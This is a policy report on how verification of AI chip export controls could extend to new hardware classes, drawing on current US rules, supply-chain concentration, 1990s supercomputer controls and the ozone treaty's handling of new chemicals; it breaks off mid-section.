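# Extending AI chip verification to new kinds of chips and computing hardware

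## What verification of AI chips covers today, and what counts as a new class

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which was developed from the chips that draw images in computer games. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands or more of such chips, connected in data centres.

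Several kinds of rules on advanced AI apply to these chips because of their physical properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes "compute", the field's word for processing power, as detectable, excludable and quantifiable: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of electricity, a seller can decline to hand over a chip, and engineers can count operations. Data and trained models, by contrast, are files that anyone who holds them can copy. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that only a few companies have the computing power to build the most capable models, and that one manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips. These properties belong to data-centre accelerators as companies now make and sell them, and apply less to other hardware. For example, a games card in a private house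 can also do AI arithmetic, but satellites can't detect it.

### The parts of a verification-backed regime

Verification means checking whether a party follows a rule, using evidence beyond that party's own word. A regime that relies on verification needs four parts: a definition of the controlled item; a duty on someone who makes, sells or holds it; a check that produces evidence of whether the duty is met; and a response when the evidence points to a violation.

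The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the newest United States rule on chips into force on 19 November 2026. The rule covers advanced chips and servers in two categories of the US control list, with related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers must obtain a licence before supplying these items to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. To check compliance, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre withholds that information, the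 supplier is presumed to have known of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or by placing parties on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign parties.

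The check is the weak part, because a supplier's file of what a data centre told it about other companies still consists mostly of unverified claims.

One of the four parts can also cover new hardware when the others don't. For example, a regulator can add a chip to the definition by publishing a notice and still have no way to learn where any of those chips are.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

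Some checks back up national export controls. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries before November. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), licences for China require that a supplier ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and that the recipient screen out unauthorised remote users.

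The available checks establish where a chip is, who has it or what it is doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) covers all three. An inspector can visit a data centre, which works but takes a lot of labour. An auditor can direct a video walkthrough, which is cheaper but easier to fake. A trusted server can time a chip's reply to a signal to set an upper limit on its distance. Research into a buyer's ownership can expose a front company before the sale, but it provides no monitoring afterwards. According to Avellar, BIS struggles to carry out even its existing checks because its budget is small and its technology is outdated, and the $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

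Ansari, writing in April 2026, is harsher, arguing that export controls assume someone can verify use after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. The November rule does address renting, mainly through paperwork, but the rest of the criticism stands. Chip tracking may also become mandatory under the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

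No international agreement in force provides for verifying AI chips. Ansari found the proposals still conceptual or in early negotiation, and diplomacy in the following months did not change that. In November ten countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes shared aims but no system for checking chips. It also reports that a planned US–Chinese mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side explained how that would work. Experts also disagree about whether rival states could verify each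 other through chip hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### Three tasks for a complete regime

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a threshold, an amount of computing power above which someone could break an agreement. A full regime would have to monitor every collection of chips above that threshold, which the paper divides into three tasks, each with its own test of success.

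- Keep monitored chips within the rules. The regime succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network meters, features inside the chips and repeat runs of declared work all serve this end. If doubt remains, the operator can cut the power.
- Bring new chips under monitoring. Here every new chip in scope has to end up in a monitored facility, so someone must follow it from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation.
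- Find hidden capacity, meaning computing hardware large enough to matter that the regime does not know about. Success means that no facility above the threshold remains unknown.

The tasks depend on one another. If tracking of new chips works perfectly, the search for hidden capacity only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, though knowing which company owns a chip doesn't establish which building it is in.

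They are more confident about the other two tasks, but under conditions that a new class of hardware could break. They cover AI accelerators but not consumer GPUs or ordinary processors. For chips without built-in security, they rely on measurements from outside the chip, and they call it an open question whether such methods cover every case. They also leave out legal and commercial friction, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Only one of the eight proposals they compare includes export controls on chips other than AI chips.

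### The few companies on which tracking rests

Tracking new chips is conceivable because so few companies can make them. An accelerator needs a logic die (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory placed beside the die), and advanced packaging to join the two. For the leading US designs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the logic and does the packaging, using a process called CoWoS, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

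TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and the Chinese firm SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include cheap chips for televisions and power supplies; Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of fabrication at the most advanced grades at about 90%. In memory, EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

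Of these points, HBM and CoWoS packaging are the best places to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, which phones and personal computers also use. Counting logic wafers would therefore include many phone chips, while an inspector who counted HBM stacks and CoWoS packages would see most accelerators and little else. But that inspector would miss a chip designed to use neither HBM nor CoWoS.

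It is unclear how long the concentration will last. Ansari sees a narrowing window, and cites estimates that on-chip security features take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. SMIC's share of the contract chipmaking market rose from 5.1% to 5.4% in one quarter, but that figure covers every grade of chip, so it can't show how long the concentration will last. A monopoly on one machine also doesn't keep a country out of chipmaking. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its 2026 revenue, although ASML sells no EUV machines there.

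### How the United States measures a chip

A definition needs a number, and the US rules use two. Both come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and BIS has since revised the thresholds built on them. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a data-sheet speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

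The second measure divides by size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area used to calculate density includes only logic dies made with advanced transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of a little over 19. The density measure is meant to catch small, efficient chips that individually fall below a TPP threshold but would match a large chip if used in sufficient numbers.

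TPP can also be totaled across all the chips in a building. The November 2026 rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA. Neither formula includes memory capacity, memory speed or the speed of the links between chips, so two chips with equal scores can differ considerably in value to an AI developer.

### Four ways for hardware to be new

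Hardware belongs to a new class when it can do what the controlled hardware does but the regime doesn't cover it. The gap can be in different parts of the regime, and the fix depends on which part.

Sometimes the definition doesn't cover a new chip because the chip scores just below a threshold or is useful in a way the formula doesn't measure. A regulator can fix this on its own by redrafting the definition.

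In other cases the definition covers a chip, but the check does not work on it. For instance, timing a chip's replies depends on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. Without attestation, the verifier cannot tell which chip replied. A rule can therefore cover accelerators from every company, while the check works only on those whose makers built in attestation. The remedy is either attestation added by the maker or measuring equipment placed around the chip.

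Other hardware is made by firms outside US jurisdiction. US law covers many foreign products made with American technology, but when a Chinese firm designs, fabricates and sells a chip at home, BIS has no licence to refuse and no supplier whose records it can demand. Redrafting the rules would not change that, so the options are an agreement with the maker's government or pressure on the maker through the goods it must import.

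Finally, some hardware may be too small and common to track individually. One consumer graphics card hardly matters, but a few thousand in one building might. Millions are in circulation, so no agency could track them all, even if a definition covered them and a check worked on each. The regime would have to monitor something larger, such as clusters or electricity use.

A single product can be new in more than one way. For example, lowering the TPP threshold could bring a consumer card within the definition without making it easier to find.

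### Three obstacles, as questions

Whenever someone proposes to widen a regime, the same three difficulties come up. Each can be rephrased as a useful question about the particular class of hardware.

Whether a check can cover a class of chips with many producers depends on how many companies have to cooperate, and whether they share a supplier or a government that could require them to. The number of brands can be misleading, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete as designers but all depend on TSMC.

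Can a buyer who wants to avoid the regime get the same computing power from hardware it does not cover, and at what extra cost? Computing power should be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount, and the cost should include the electricity, networking and engineering time that weaker chips need. The rule still has some effect if avoiding it triples the buyer's costs.

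Weak industry support raises the questions of whether chipmakers will build the check, or at least tolerate it, and whether a government can manage without them if they refuse. Companies have reason to overstate the difficulty. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review). Foster has nothing in writing and has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If his account is accurate, the obstacle for Nvidia's chips was the company's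 willingness, which a statute can change. His account does not show whether other makers' chips could do the same.

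## The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried once to keep a verified control on computing hardware while the hardware changed. It restricted exports of supercomputers because governments can use them to simulate nuclear explosions, work on codes and design weapons. The rules defined supercomputers numerically, placed obligations on exporters, and provided for inspections in the buyer's country and fines. The controls quickly became outdated. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop computer ran dozens of times faster than the supercomputers that the early controls covered.

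### An agreement between two suppliers

The United States first controlled exports through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), a group of governments formed in 1949 to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members shared a list of controlled goods, and the committee could stop an export from any member state. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes computer controls before the 1990s as fairly simple, since only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them.

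In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two major producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to third parties, including the non-communist countries that CoCom's rules did not cover. They would not sell to buyers known to be developing weapons. Together they could control nearly the whole supply if both kept to the same limit.

A licence could also impose conditions on the buyer. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), lists the available safeguards. The buyer might have to restrict access to the computer, let US officials or the manufacturer inspect it at short notice and review its programs, or accept remote electronic monitoring. A licence could also require inspection of the computer's logs and outputs. These safeguards covered how the computer was used as well as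 where it was. But Commerce Department officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the safeguards the exporter's responsibility.

CoCom dissolved in 1994, after its members failed to agree on which countries the export controls should target. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is voluntary. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may sell what another has just refused to sell.

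### MTOPS and its moving threshold

Regulators measured computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. This was the speed a computer could reach in principle, which could be quite different from its speed on a real task. Manufacturers calculated the MTOPS figure for every processor and system they sold.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The following year the United States decided on its own to raise the limit under its agreement with Japan to 2,000. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500, so the two suppliers were applying different limits before the fastest growth in computing power began. In 1994 the general American threshold also became 1,500.

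In January 1996, a new system sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe, Japan and other close partners needed no licence. Exports to a second group, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier contained about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Exports to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were effectively banned. The table gives the general threshold for 1992 and 1994, and the threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier from 1996.

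| Change announced or in force | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in third-tier countries started at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and rose to 6,500 in 1999. The separate military limit ended in August 2000.

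The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. According to BIS, an official review found that widely available systems had exceeded the 1995 control levels. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996 an exporter would have needed a licence to send the faster of these to a civilian buyer in China.

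Officials based the later limits on what the industry was about to sell. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and that manufacturers expected computers with eight newer processors, scoring 26,000, to be widely available early in 2001. The government therefore set the limit just above that, at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 was reportedly chosen the same way, since it matched a popular server configuration with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

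This procedure kept the rule from covering everyday products, but it did not consider what a foreign army or weapons laboratory could do with the extra speed. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying the August 2000 increase discussed 22 applications but did not assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the next increase on similar grounds.

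### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

The 1996 thresholds drew on research at Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested the premises on which the controls rested and tried to find the level at which control stopped working. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, repeated the exercise and set out the premises:

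- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them people can solve these problems badly or not at all.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

A useful threshold must be high enough that officials can keep track of the machines above it, and low enough to cover the machines needed for important military work. If the lowest level that officials can control rises above what that work requires, no threshold is useful.

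The 1995 study used six factors to assess how controllable a computer was: its power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether the maker sold it directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. A room-sized machine that the maker installs for a few dozen customers is easier to track than a small one that resellers sell by the thousand and owners can expand themselves. A computer became uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. The study estimated that this would happen about two years after a model went on open sale, because owners would then start replacing their machines and the makers would lose track of the old ones.

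On this basis, Goodman and his co-authors put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many US national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others at 10,000 or more, which still left a little room for a threshold. The 1998 study found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that needed a computer that could still be controlled.

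GAO criticized the 1995 study's evidence. The study assumed that computers would leak to countries of concern and that the cost of preventing this was intolerable, but it never estimated that cost. Its cut-offs were vague, with the number of units at which tracking became difficult ranging from 200 to several thousand. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked for this. The principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study called everything below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

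GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Three Japanese firms competed globally, while a German and a British firm sold mostly within Europe. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to those of the United States, so computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from unrestricted foreign sources. The Commerce Department dismissed the foreign availability test as an outdated Cold War concept, though it had told Congress in its annual report that year that setting controls above the level of foreign availability was the key to making them effective.

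The two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO asked who else would sell China a supercomputer and found hardly anyone, while the Stanford researchers asked whether thousands of American machines could be tracked through resellers and second owners. GAO showed that the researchers had not proved their figures, but it did not produce better ones. GAO official Harold Johnson said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) that GAO had not tried to determine the right threshold.

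### The duty to check every machine

The 1996 reform shifted much of the work of screening buyers to exporters. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. When a sale didn't need a licence, the seller had to decide whether the buyer was civilian or military, which was hard in China without government intelligence. Sellers also had to record where each machine above 2,000 MTOPS went. GAO found that one company named a single intermediary although it used several, and that another listed the end use of several computers as "resale".

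Two cases embarrassed the US government. In the first, IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, after Washington had refused to approve exports for nuclear work. The laboratory certainly had people who could use them. Its head of computational mathematics co-wrote a paper on whether such computers could be controlled (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, in *High-Performance Computing*). An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of talks, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In the second case, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. The computer came back to the United States in November 1997.

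That same month Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The sale needed a licence if the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days. The Commerce Department also had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such computer, a visit to confirm that it was where the exporter said it would be. To raise the notification threshold, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months.

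The Commerce Department had little experience of checking on that scale. In the previous three calendar years, embassy staff had made 20 visits to check computers, and teams from headquarters had made 19 more in 1997. None of these visits was in China, although American firms had sent 77 high-performance computers there between January 1996 and September 1997. China did not allow such visits at the time, but agreed in June 1998 to accept them. The United Kingdom, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors, but did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

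In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the official in charge of export enforcement, testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some of the computers awaiting inspection were by then too slow to be controlled. The delay mattered more for others, because the Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines with possible military uses. Congress had eased the inspection requirement in 1999 by tying the threshold for visits to the threshold for notification. Each increase in the notification threshold then reduced the number of new inspections required, but it also removed checks that Congress had wanted in 1997.

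GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined checks on all goods with both civilian and military uses. From fiscal year 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed checks on 428 of them, about 6%. Inspectors rated 82% of the checks as favourable, but they sometimes applied that rating loosely. In 62 of the favourable checks, nobody had seen the item. Inspectors had often visited the importer's office and accepted its account of what the actual users were doing. These figures cover everything from cameras to chemicals, so they can't give a rate for computers alone.

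Even on a thorough visit, inspectors could learn little about how a computer was used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no computer training. An expert could find out by analysing the data inside the machine, but this was expensive and intrusive. In GAO's later survey, about two-thirds of the inspectors who replied said that it was easy to check licence conditions on digital computers. The two accounts are compatible if the conditions concerned things an inspector can see, such as where the computer stood or whether it had a network connection. An inspector could not tell from either of these whether the computer was used to simulate weather or warheads on other days.

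The Commerce Department objected that GAO expected too much of the visits. It wrote that a visit was valid for "one point in time" but could still warn licensing officials about an unreliable buyer. That is a reasonable argument for a modest tool, but in its own guidance the department had called such visits the first line of defence against illegal transfers. Officials also told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a visit.

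### Clusters of ordinary computers

The threshold applied to single machines, but by the late 1990s a buyer no longer needed a single powerful machine. Engineers had learned to connect many ordinary computers into a cluster with commercial network equipment and divide a calculation among them. Each computer could be far below the threshold when it left the United States.

The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. Six months later the government set the new limit for single machines at 28,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could assemble two and a half times that performance from uncontrolled parts. India, a third-tier country, already had a cluster at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific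 Research. Another Indian facility advertised a cluster despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List as a risk for diverting goods to weapons work.

A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that building one took less skill than running it. Without the software that a supercomputer maker supplied, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. This made the controls harder to avoid, mostly because clusters required more labour and expertise, but the Los Alamos officials believed that China and India had the expertise to build them.

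Buyers could also expand a single machine after delivery by adding processors. In 1998, GAO asked government agencies for cases of countries of concern illegally upgrading American computers, and the agencies provided no evidence of any. But the following year, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that Chinese users were linking weaker machines to gain speed. Such linking did not necessarily break any rule, so a search for violations could easily miss it.

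GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the control system. Officials could count processors instead of operations, but engineers disagreed about what counted as a processor. They could tie the limit to a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, or rate each machine at the highest speed its owner could reach by upgrading it. Rating machines this way would have accounted for upgrades, but users could still have linked several machines after delivery. Officials could also raise the threshold to the performance that clusters could achieve. McLoughlin and Fergusson also describe a proposal to restrict the switches and cables that joined computers together, which critics thought futile because other countries sold them cheaply.

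### The industry's case and the new measure

Computer companies wanted higher thresholds or none. They argued that foreign rivals would take the sales that American firms had to refuse, and that these sales paid for the research on which the US military now depended. Their strongest argument was that MTOPS no longer described modern computers. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast the computer fetched data from memory or how its parts were connected. Government, industry and academic experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

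The commercial argument had less support. GAO had found little foreign competition, and in 2004 China bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth $35 million that year. These figures do not suggest an industry in danger, though they may understate the cost of the controls because they leave out sales that companies never attempted because of them.

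Companies also influenced the threshold less visibly. They supplied the production forecasts that the government used to work out which computers would soon be impossible to control, and their representatives sat on the technical advisory committee. No outsider could have predicted the next year's processors as well, so officials relied on the regulated firms' forecasts to set a threshold that limited how much those firms could sell.

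By January 2001 President Clinton favoured ending controls on high-performance computers because he saw no meaningful standard for them, but the 1998 act required him to keep the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded that no number, including MTOPS, could measure a system adequately. Supporters of MTOPS answered that an imperfect number that everybody used was better than none. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's provisions on computers.

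The Wassenaar members approved a new measure of computer performance, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. It measures how many additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that much scientific work requires. The unit is the weighted teraflop, based on trillions of such operations per second. BIS required exporters to report licensed shipments of computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops to third-tier countries.

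The new measure suited scientific supercomputers better, but critics of the idea had already pointed out that it replaced one measure of speed with another. A buyer could still link uncontrolled machines after delivery. The measure also works poorly for AI, since a chip that does most of its work on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers can train a model extremely fast and still score very low. TPP, the current US measure for AI chips, counts operations on these shorter numbers.

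### Which features carry over to AI chips

TPP has the same main technical defect as MTOPS, because it also ignores memory and the connections between chips. A fixed threshold for AI chips will also need regular revision, and officials will again depend on manufacturers to tell them which chips are coming. The experience of 1999 to 2002 suggests that officials should decide beforehand what they are trying to prevent. Otherwise the sales forecast will be the only firm figure they have, and they will set the threshold to match it.

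Clustering matters even more now than it did in the 1990s, because developers of large AI models routinely use clusters. A limit on individual chips therefore does little to restrict the total computing power a buyer can assemble. The remote-access rule of November 2026 avoids part of the earlier mistake by adding up the computing power that a data centre provides, but it still depends on somebody knowing what hardware the data centre contains.

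Inspectors would face the same problem as their predecessors, who could confirm that a computer was present but not what it was doing. But one visit to a modern data centre can cover thousands of chips, whereas the 1998 duty broke down because hundreds of machines were scattered among many buyers. Electronic checks may reduce the number of visits, but experts whom GAO consulted in 2000 said that tagging computers and monitoring them remotely would need the user's cooperation, that the user could tamper with the tag, and that foreign customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. Security features inside a chip could make tampering harder, but they would not stop customers from choosing another supplier.

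The Stanford premises are also still a sensible test. BIS defended its 2022 controls partly on the ground that advanced chips are critical to developing weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, which repeats the first premise. Demand for computing power may have changed in the regulators' favour. Many military tasks of the 1990s needed a fixed amount of computing, and ordinary computers soon supplied it. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, had used a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, far less than a desktop offered by 2004. Developers of the leading AI models, however, keep using more computing power as it becomes available. A control that preserves a gap between countries could therefore keep having an effect even as all chips get faster. It would do much less to keep a particular capability out of reach if the computing power needed for that capability becomes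 cheap.

The largest difference between the 1990s and today is concentrated manufacture. American companies also dominated the supercomputer market in the 1990s, but the controls still failed because clusters used the same processors as office computers, which manufacturers expected to make in the tens of thousands per month. No government could restrict those processors without restricting the whole computer trade. Leading AI accelerators depend on HBM and advanced packaging, which a regime can count without counting every laptop. The regime loses that advantage if developers can get comparable results from consumer graphics cards or from accelerators built without the scarce parts.

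## How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties took in new substances

Governments adapted the supercomputer controls of the 1990s mainly by raising a threshold until little remained above it. Two international treaties have kept up with new substances by adding them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the use of poisons as weapons. Governments extended the ozone treaty through amendments that each country had to ratify, while the CWC has a quicker procedure that needs no ratification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, unlike the CWC, has no inspections, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001.

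### Why manufacturers accepted the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and formed the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and the released chlorine destroys ozone. British scientists reported abnormally low ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

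A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest was the American firm DuPont. In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry association DuPont had founded, was still arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Later that year it said large future increases in CFCs would be unacceptable, and American industry supported international controls before the negotiations began. But DuPont told Congress in 1987 that no imminent crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", and in March 1988 its chairman still saw no need for dramatic cuts. Later that month the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

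DuPont's objection to unilateral rules made commercial sense because an American limit would have let foreign competitors take its customers, whereas a treaty limited everyone. The big producers could also sell replacements such as hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which did many of the same jobs as CFCs with much less damage to the ozone layer. The ozone depletion potential of HCFCs runs from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 0.6 to 1 for CFCs, on a scale where the common refrigerant CFC-11 scores 1. Governments could request exemptions for uses that had no substitute, such as some asthma inhalers, and a standing panel of technical experts reviewed the requests every year.

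In 1989, industrialised countries froze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, and they had to end both by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change. Seven industrialised and seven developing countries run the fund, giving donors and recipients equal seats. CFCs had few producers and workable substitutes, and poorer countries received money to replace them. Because all three conditions were present, it is hard to tell how the phase-out would have gone without one of them.

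### Why HFCs needed an amendment

Countries can change the Montreal Protocol in two ways. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a substance already on its list, and it binds every party without ratification. Adding a substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 added several other ozone-depleting chemicals, including the HCFCs that were replacing CFCs.

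Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) then replaced both CFCs and HCFCs. They contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, so the protocol did not list them and had no HFC timetable that governments could adjust. But many HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. To control them, governments had to agree to use an ozone treaty to address a climate problem, which the treaty had made worse by encouraging the switch to HFCs.

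Micronesia proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed something similar the next year. Governments agreed on the text of the Kigali Amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It entered into force in January 2019, after 20 parties had ratified it, but China and India joined only in 2021 and the United States in October 2022. About 175 parties had joined by 2026. Industrialised countries must cut their HFC consumption by 85% by 2036. China and Brazil have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%, and India and several other hot countries have until 2047 to make their cuts.

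The protocol already had a reporting system, expert panels and a fund, and most of this could be reused for HFCs. But countries had to consent to the new obligation, so thirteen years passed between the first proposal and American ratification.

### Checking the reports against the air

Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports how much of every controlled substance its country produces, imports and exports. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and one country's reported exports should roughly match what other countries report as imports. These reports can't reveal a factory that a government hides or doesn't know about, and the protocol has no routine international inspections to look for one. But CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them without any government's permission.

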